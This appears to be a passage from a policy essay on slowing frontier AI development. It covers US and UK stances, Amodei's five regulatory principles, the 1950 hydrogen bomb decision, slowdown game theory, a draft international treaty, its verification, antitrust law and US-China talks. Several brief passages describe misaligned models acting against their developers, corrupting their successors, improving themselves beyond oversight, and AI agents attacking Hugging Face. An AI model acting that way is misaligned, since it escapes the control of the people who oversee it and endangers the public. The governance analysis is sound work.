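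According to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026), Trump argues against a slowdown because it could give Chinese companies an advantage and because federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. The argument about China has some force, but it depends on how large the American lead is. The argument about law enforcement does not apply to a model that acts against its own developer, because there may be no one to arrest.

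On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and securities regulator with no background in technology. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, they have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to recommend what the federal government should do. They will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents. Under its charter, the force is to strengthen the government's response using existing powers, so it cannot stop a model.

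Clayton has argued against a pause because other countries are still developing AI. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, adding that being first would put the United States in a better position to deal with the dangers. Being first would help with dangers from adversaries, but the United States would also have to control the AI it had built.

David Sacks, who held the informal title of AI czar before Clayton and still advises Trump, has supported the idea of a slowdown. He told the companies' leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", which returns the decision to companies that say they cannot safely make it alone.

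### Britain's warning

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, took a very different view on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. His evidence was a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

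10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to accept. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and plans to seek an agreement through the G20 group of large economies next year.

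None of the measures Burnham announced would let a British official halt a model. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. His party's manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but a year ago LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had still not introduced a bill. A British law could matter more than Britain's size suggests, because Google DeepMind is based in London.

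Britain has more expertise than formal power, and the opposite is true of the United States. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the British institute's American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget.

China's government has acknowledged the same danger but rejected the American proposals for dealing with it. Its AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook".

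### Amodei's five principles

On the day of Burnham's warning, Amodei published an outline for American legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and has five parts:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess a new frontier model when it starts training it and when it starts using it internally, as well as at release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
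- **Testing and audits.** A government agency, or private organisations that it licenses, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block release, training or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to accept them, much as large banks accept supervisors who work inside the bank.
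- **A speed limit.** A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would apply to every frontier company, and an agency could extend it.
- **Pacing.** An agency such as CAISSI would set capability thresholds and the safety standard that goes with each. It could block a model that passed a threshold without meeting the standard, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

Amodei had asked for much less in his June essay, which compared AI models to aircraft and proposed that the government be able to block or reverse a release. OpenAI's plan from the same month gave its evaluator no such power, as *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out. By November, Amodei was proposing that the power also cover training and internal use. This matters more for misalignment than any other change in the proposal, because a model can corrupt its successor without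 being released.

He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed every rule.

Some politicians think the proposal is too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, which he and Senator Bernie Sanders have put into a bill. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Both the proposal and the ban may then get more attention, though Trump could veto either.

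### Captured, misinformed or arbitrary regulators

One blunt objection is that Anthropic would end up regulating its competitors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that almost everyone qualified to audit a frontier company comes from a safety movement with close ties to Anthropic. It gives no evidence for its claims about personal relationships, but the pool of qualified people is small, and Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, has a joint business with the company. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, adds in remarks carried by Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam expects the large companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

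Amodei answers that small companies would be exempt, but that depends on where the law sets the threshold. A critic quoted by Hot Air says that draft legislation from Anthropic covers models trained with $10^{25}$ operations, while California and New York set the threshold at $10^{26}$ and today's frontier models use about $10^{27}$. If so, the law could cover a company with 1% of the leaders' computing power. Diario TI reports that an Anthropic draft that became known in October would have overridden state laws, although Amodei's essay says federal law mostly should not do so. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI believes the company is lobbying for minimal oversight. Legislators should judge Anthropic more by its draft bills than by its chief executive's essays.

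Regulators may also lack the information to make good decisions. Amodei concedes in his June essay that they often do, and that a technology's effects can be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but can't see how to write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He asks who would audit the reports and who would decide whether they were good enough. An agency with $10 million a year would struggle to audit and judge reports from several companies at once. Embedded evaluators would help if they reported to the agency as well as the company.

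The events of 2026 give the most support to the fear that governments will decide arbitrarily. In June the Commerce Department shut down a product that hundreds of millions of people used, without explaining its evidence in writing. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract talks with the company failed. A judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). A government that is also a customer could use power over training to punish a developer for a failed deal.

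In June, Amodei wanted to limit the blocking power to four named risks and add protection against favouritism. The November outline requires a defined procedure, but it also lets an agency block a model that poses no imminent danger, and it proposes no thresholds. That gives officials more discretion than the June version did. One remedy would let the agency order a short stop on suspicion, but the order would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing to a court within a few weeks. The court could see the confidential evidence even if the public could not.

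Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from October 2025, would avoid the problem by not regulating development. Developers would publish their safety practices, and courts would make them pay for any harm they caused. Liability works for harms that a company can compensate, but it works badly for a loss of control, after which there may be no functioning court and no company able to pay. Both thezvi and Amodei want to keep liability but think it is not enough on its own.

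### The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949–50

After Trump rejected a slowdown, Alberto compared the dispute to the one between the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and President Truman. The best-documented part of that history is the decision on the hydrogen bomb, when the U.S. government considered renouncing a powerful technology that a rival might be developing.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. Some scientists and politicians responded by calling for an all-out effort to build "the Super", a bomb that would use nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired.

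In the committee's report of 30 October, all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to develop the weapon, although they thought such an effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Six of them wrote that the United States should never build it. They argued that a bomb with no upper limit to its power was a weapon for exterminating civilians, and that restraint might set an example. They also thought the American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviet Union built one anyway. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting all countries to pledge not to develop the weapon, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

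Supporters of the hydrogen bomb answered that Stalin would not forgo it just because the United States did. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called renouncing the weapon "foolhardy altruism" and considered it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have it when the United States did not.

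Truman met his three senior advisers on the hydrogen bomb for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. By the usual account, he asked whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and replied that the United States had no choice. American officials had no firm evidence of a Soviet hydrogen bomb programme, but inferred one from the Soviet atomic test. The inference seemed more plausible two days later, when British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on early ideas for the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos and had passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

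The inference was correct. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes Soviet theoretical work that began well before Truman's decision. By the end of 1948, the physicist Andrei Sakharov had proposed a workable design. Sakharov wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and continued the work.

Calculations in 1950 showed that the American design for the Super, a hydrogen bomb, would probably not work, and Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller did not find a better approach until 1951. The United States tested a device of about 10 megatons in November 1952. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 had about a twenty-fifth of that power, and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb of the more powerful kind until November 1955.

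Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, concluded in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have followed the committee's advice at little risk. Two weeks after the 1952 test, the United States exploded an ordinary atomic bomb of about 500 kilotons, more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953. It could have begun its own hydrogen bomb after seeing a Soviet test and still had a far larger arsenal. York's conclusion is compatible with Sakharov's that restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme. However, York knew the dates of the Soviet tests, which Truman did not. A Soviet bomb had just surprised Truman's officials, and they had reason to distrust their estimates of when the next would come.

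Truman asked whether the rival could do it, but he most needed to know how soon, and what the United States would lose by coming second. Clayton's argument has the same gap, because the fact that other countries are developing AI does not show how long the United States could safely wait.

The comparison fails in several respects, some of which favor restraint and others continued development. A hydrogen bomb has no aims, and it stays in storage until someone orders its use. A misaligned model endangers the country that builds it, so restraint has a benefit even if the rival continues. In 1950, however, a large stock of atomic bombs could deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and nobody knows whether weaker AI systems could deter or contain a much stronger one. Giving up better AI could also deprive civilians of medical treatments, while giving up the Super meant no loss for them.

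Fermi and Rabi thought a pledge might work without inspectors because a bomb test leaves radioactive debris that other countries can collect. AI training releases nothing comparable into the air. Truman could have ended the American programme by refusing to fund it, since the government owned the laboratories. An American president who wanted to stop AI development today would be dealing with several private companies and would need a legal power that Congress has not created.

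## Agreements to slow down together

An American law can hold back every American developer, but it leaves Chinese companies free to catch up. In July 2026, AI employees asked for help with this problem in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

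The letter calls for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI progress, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to the letter, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). The effort is meant to be international because no single company or country can slow things down alone, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains. Signing such a modest request is little evidence of whether an executive would accept a binding limit.

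### Why a joint slowdown can fail

Two developers may both prefer a joint slowdown but fail to achieve one, either because neither trusts the other to stop (a trust dilemma) or because each gains by continuing even if the other stops (a prisoner's dilemma).

In the earlier example of two evenly matched developers, suppose first that a developer raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55% by continuing while the other pauses to test its model. The tables show the average value of each outcome, first for A and then for B.

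| Trust dilemma | B pauses | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 23.1, 23.1 | 5.9, 22.6 |
| **A goes on** | 22.6, 5.9 | 7.0, 7.0 |

A does slightly better by pausing if B pauses, but does better by continuing if B continues. A should therefore pause if it thinks B is more than about two-thirds likely to pause, and good information about B could be enough to get both to pause.

Now suppose that the head start raises the chance of winning to 70%.

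| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 23.1, 23.1 | −6.4, 30.1 |
| **A goes on** | 30.1, −6.4 | 7.0, 7.0 |

Here A does better by continuing development whatever B does, so information about B's intentions doesn't help. An agreement can still work if B can catch A cheating and respond. If B responds by resuming development, both end up with 7.0, and A can no longer expect to gain by cheating once B has more than about a 30% chance of catching it. This assumes that B finds out before A has gained much of a head start, which is hard to ensure when AI is improving quickly.

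In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI leaders that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing alone. Slowing alone is risky in both games, so two developers who don't trust each other will race in either one. Their racing is therefore not evidence of which game they are playing.

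It would be more useful to know how large a head start a developer would gain by cheating. This depends on how much the newest models speed up research, which METR tried to measure at Anthropic, and on whether rivals could catch up afterwards. It would also help to know each side's private estimate of the danger. If each model has only a 1% chance of being misaligned, each developer's payoff is about 49 if both continue and 41 if both pause, so a joint slowdown isn't worth negotiating.

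Public statements are weak evidence, because in both games each side wants the other to stop and so has a reason to sound willing to stop too. Actions that require giving something up are better evidence. For example, a government that let foreign inspectors into its datacentres would give up some of its ability to cheat. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that companies will accept some delay without a promise from their rivals, but the pauses were too short to show what the companies would do if a pause threatened their position.

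### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed text that governments could negotiate from. Scher and colleagues work at MIRI and think that AI developers are not on track to align a superintelligence before building one. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the agreement, but want a text ready in case that changes.

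An agreement first needs a limit that both sides can recognise. The draft defines its limits by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, but new ones would have to be trained with far less computation than today's best, which reportedly take about $10^{27}$ operations. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

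A limit on operations gets weaker as researchers find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the legal limit could, in a little over six years, match the capability of a run that uses $10^{27}$ operations today. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

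The draft therefore also restricts research into more capable general AI, while allowing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Their reason for including the ban is sound if the aim is to stop progress for decades, because a limit on computing power alone would eventually have to cover home computers. A pause of a year or two could do without the ban, because algorithms would improve only three- to ninefold in that time.

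Under the draft, countries would respond to a detected breach with diplomacy and economic sanctions first, and could then disrupt the project in other ways. They would also keep AI chips and chipmaking machines away from countries that had not signed. Scher and colleagues think an American halt alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a deal between only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

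Other countries would have to respond quickly, because the draft lets countries keep their chips, and a government that openly left the agreement could start a large training run almost at once. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, a government might need a decade or more to rebuild them, and the others would have time to intervene. But people would also lose the AI services they already use. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version and rely on inspectors to give enough warning.

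Finally, the signatories need to know when the agreement ends. The suggested conditions include a field of alignment research with a record of success over many years, wide agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and a single AI project under international monitoring. A government confident in its own scientists could claim that these conditions had been met while its rival claimed that they hadn't, so it would help to agree in advance on who decides.

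### What inspectors could check

Inspectors have a good chance of finding a frontier training project because it needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Inspectors would find it much harder to learn what a small team of researchers had discovered.

| Question | How inspectors could answer it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Sales records, reports from owners, intelligence, surprise inspections | Smuggled chips, or chips sold before tracking began |
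| Is there an undeclared datacentre? | Power use, satellite images, whistleblowers | Many small sites |
| Are the chips training a new model? | Inspectors on site, and later tamper-resistant devices in the chips | Research that uses an existing model |
| Did a permitted run use only approved methods? | Training records and code | A new method disguised as an old one |
| Has anyone found a better algorithm? | Interviews with researchers, whistleblowers, intelligence | An idea that a small team keeps to itself |

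Under the draft, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip did $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, which is optimistic, 16 of them would need about two years to complete a run of $10^{24}$ operations. The rule therefore works well against runs large enough to be banned, but less well against smaller runs that require approval, because the same chips could reach $10^{22}$ operations in about a week.

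Monitoring power use also works better for large sites than for small ones. A site with 100,000 of these chips draws more than 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city, and is hard to hide. Sixteen chips draw perhaps 20 kilowatts, which an office building can supply. A cheater could spread a large run over many small sites, but would then have to move enormous amounts of data between them, and more people would have to keep the secret.

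The hardest thing to check is how people use existing models. A model runs on the chips in the same way whether it is answering customers' questions or designing its successor, so an inspector could learn that a datacentre was not training anything and still not know which of these was happening. To find out, the inspector would have to read the model's work, which may be the company's most valuable secret. METR's staff could look at this kind of material inside Anthropic, but the Chinese government would have no particular reason to trust METR.

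A waiting period, which restricts only the use of a new model in research, would burden companies less than a ban on large training runs, but China and the United States would find it much harder to verify. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before anyone built models that could substantially automate AI research, partly because controls on using models are more intrusive than controls on training them. Since they published the draft in November 2025, Anthropic has reported that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its research work, so a treaty that covered only training would now leave out some of the activity that most worries people.

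Inspection also has drawbacks for honest countries. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to datacentres until secure devices in the chips could do part of their job, and they might learn commercial or military secrets. Governments could also misuse their power to track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. This argument is strong only if superintelligence is close, because the surveillance would start immediately and might precede that threat by decades.

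### AI 2040 and its fallback

AI Futures Project published a less restrictive plan in July 2026. In the scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The plan depends on the United States and China jointly running a system of AI regulation, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the material. In the story, the American government comes to support this in the late 2020s, after several alarming new models convince it that events are getting out of control.

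Under Plan A, AI keeps improving, but slowly and in public. The blogger Antoine Buteau describes the plan as an international bargain over computing power. Companies make their research transparent, many companies and countries nearly catch up with the leaders, and no state can safely turn a large datacentre into a sudden superintelligence project. Life in the scenario still changes very quickly, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work.

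Letting others catch up gives China and smaller countries a reason to sign, because the agreement wouldn't keep them behind. It also makes a breakdown more dangerous. If Plan A collapsed after ten years, it could leave many closely matched competitors where there had once been only a few, and in the formal race models, teams cut more corners on safety when they are close together.

Plan A allows more research than the draft treaty, so someone might find an algorithm that needs far fewer chips, which would make the controls ineffective. The draft treaty is meant to prevent that discovery, but its signatories would have to restrict research for decades, and the world could face the same problem again if they gave up. Plan A is more attractive if ten years of careful work on steadily better models would be enough to solve alignment, since people would get many of the benefits along the way.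 The draft treaty is better if nobody can make those models safe to study.

Lifland would accept either and calls the MIRI draft Plan S. If negotiations fail, he would fall back on Plan B, in which American companies go no faster than they must to stay ahead and the United States uses various means to slow China down.

Plan B affects the negotiations even if nobody carries it out. It makes refusal less attractive to China, because refusing would bring an American campaign against its AI industry. But American preparations for that campaign also give China reason to suspect that the proposed agreement is part of it. The United States could reduce that suspicion by publicly promising to relax specific chip controls once inspections are working.

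### What companies can promise one another

Companies could act sooner than governments by making conditional pledges, in which each promises to slow down if its rivals do. In a trust dilemma, a company loses little by making such a pledge if the others refuse. Once every company has made the pledge, none has to risk slowing down first.

OpenAI made an early pledge of this kind in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. But OpenAI would decide which project qualified, so a rival could hardly rely on the promise. A more useful pledge would name the companies that have to join, the work each would stop, and an outsider who would confirm that they had stopped. Without that outsider, every company could wait indefinitely for proof that the others had stopped.

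A joint pause may also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking it, even if their reason is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court did not accept this as a justification.

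AI companies that agree to slow down together could be sued under antitrust law. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution from cars, and the carmakers settled. AI companies could argue that their delay would protect the public, whereas the carmakers' delay harmed it, but relying on a court to agree would be a considerable legal risk.

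Under antitrust law, a company can generally pause by itself and explain why, but negotiating privately with rivals over how long to pause is much riskier. The risk of a public pledge to pause if rivals do too is somewhere in between, since the Federal Trade Commission has treated public offers to raise prices if competitors do the same as invitations to collude. This legal risk may be one reason the companies have found it easier to match each other on outside evaluators than on the speed of development. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some of the coordination that would do most for pacing is "legally challenging" and needs the government's support.

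Congress could solve the problem by exempting safety agreements from competition law, though a broad exemption might let the largest companies divide up the market. It could also impose the limit itself, since companies that obey the same law are not making an agreement with one another. The president already has some power to help under the Defense Production Act. The act gives companies some protection from competition suits when they make voluntary agreements that serve national defence, if the government approves and supervises those agreements. Using it to slow AI development would be unusual, because Congress passed it to increase production.

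### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Later that year the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries.

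In September, the two governments discussed AI during a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this their first dialogue on the subject. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American account, in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and the Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), agree on these points, and neither mentions a limit on developing AI.

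If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, China might mistake it for a deliberate American attack. The channel could give the United States a credible way to explain what happened. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, although California requires companies to report to the state. These reporting systems would also give both countries part of what they need to monitor a slowdown.

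Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding may help prevent an accidental war, but it would not keep a misaligned model from working on its successor.

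At the same summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump later told reporters that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the governments had scheduled their next round of AI talks for 27 November.

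The governments kept competing throughout. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China threatened to retaliate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

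### Whether China would agree and comply

There are good reasons to think China would refuse a slowdown. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Restrictions on chips make that suspicion reasonable. China is also close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, and a freeze would keep it behind.

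But a freeze would also stop the United States from pulling further ahead, which matters greatly if AI that builds better AI turns a lead of months into a permanent one. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under their agreement, and Plan A is designed to let others catch up. China would gain more from either plan than from a slowdown that preserved the American lead. The Chinese government has also warned about AI that improves itself, though it may take that danger less seriously than the draft treaty requires.

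American reluctance is at least as large an obstacle. Bessent wants American companies to stay at the frontier because he sees their models as the best defence against Chinese ones. The United States has not offered a joint slowdown, so China's refusal to stop first is poor evidence that it would reject one.

China might also sign and then cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no routine inspections, and ran a huge secret weapons programme for years afterwards. Arms control worked better when governments could check compliance. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors at each other's missile factories and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The United States later accused Russia of breaking that treaty, but by then the inspections had ended.

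A secret AI project would have to rely on chips that inspectors had missed. If China hid 5% of its chips, a training run that would take three months on all of them would take five years on the hidden ones. Better algorithms or more smuggled chips would shorten this, but the other signatories would still have much longer to notice the project than they would in an open race. The people running it would also risk building a misaligned model, the danger that led their government to sign.

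Tighter export controls may make cheating easier in the long run. They slow Chinese developers now, but they also encourage China to build its own chip industry. Bessent said that China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it can still buy while it tries to develop its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. Tracking advanced chips is practical today because few companies can make them. If China learns to produce them in large numbers, foreign inspectors will have to count the output of Chinese factories, which they can do only if China lets them in.
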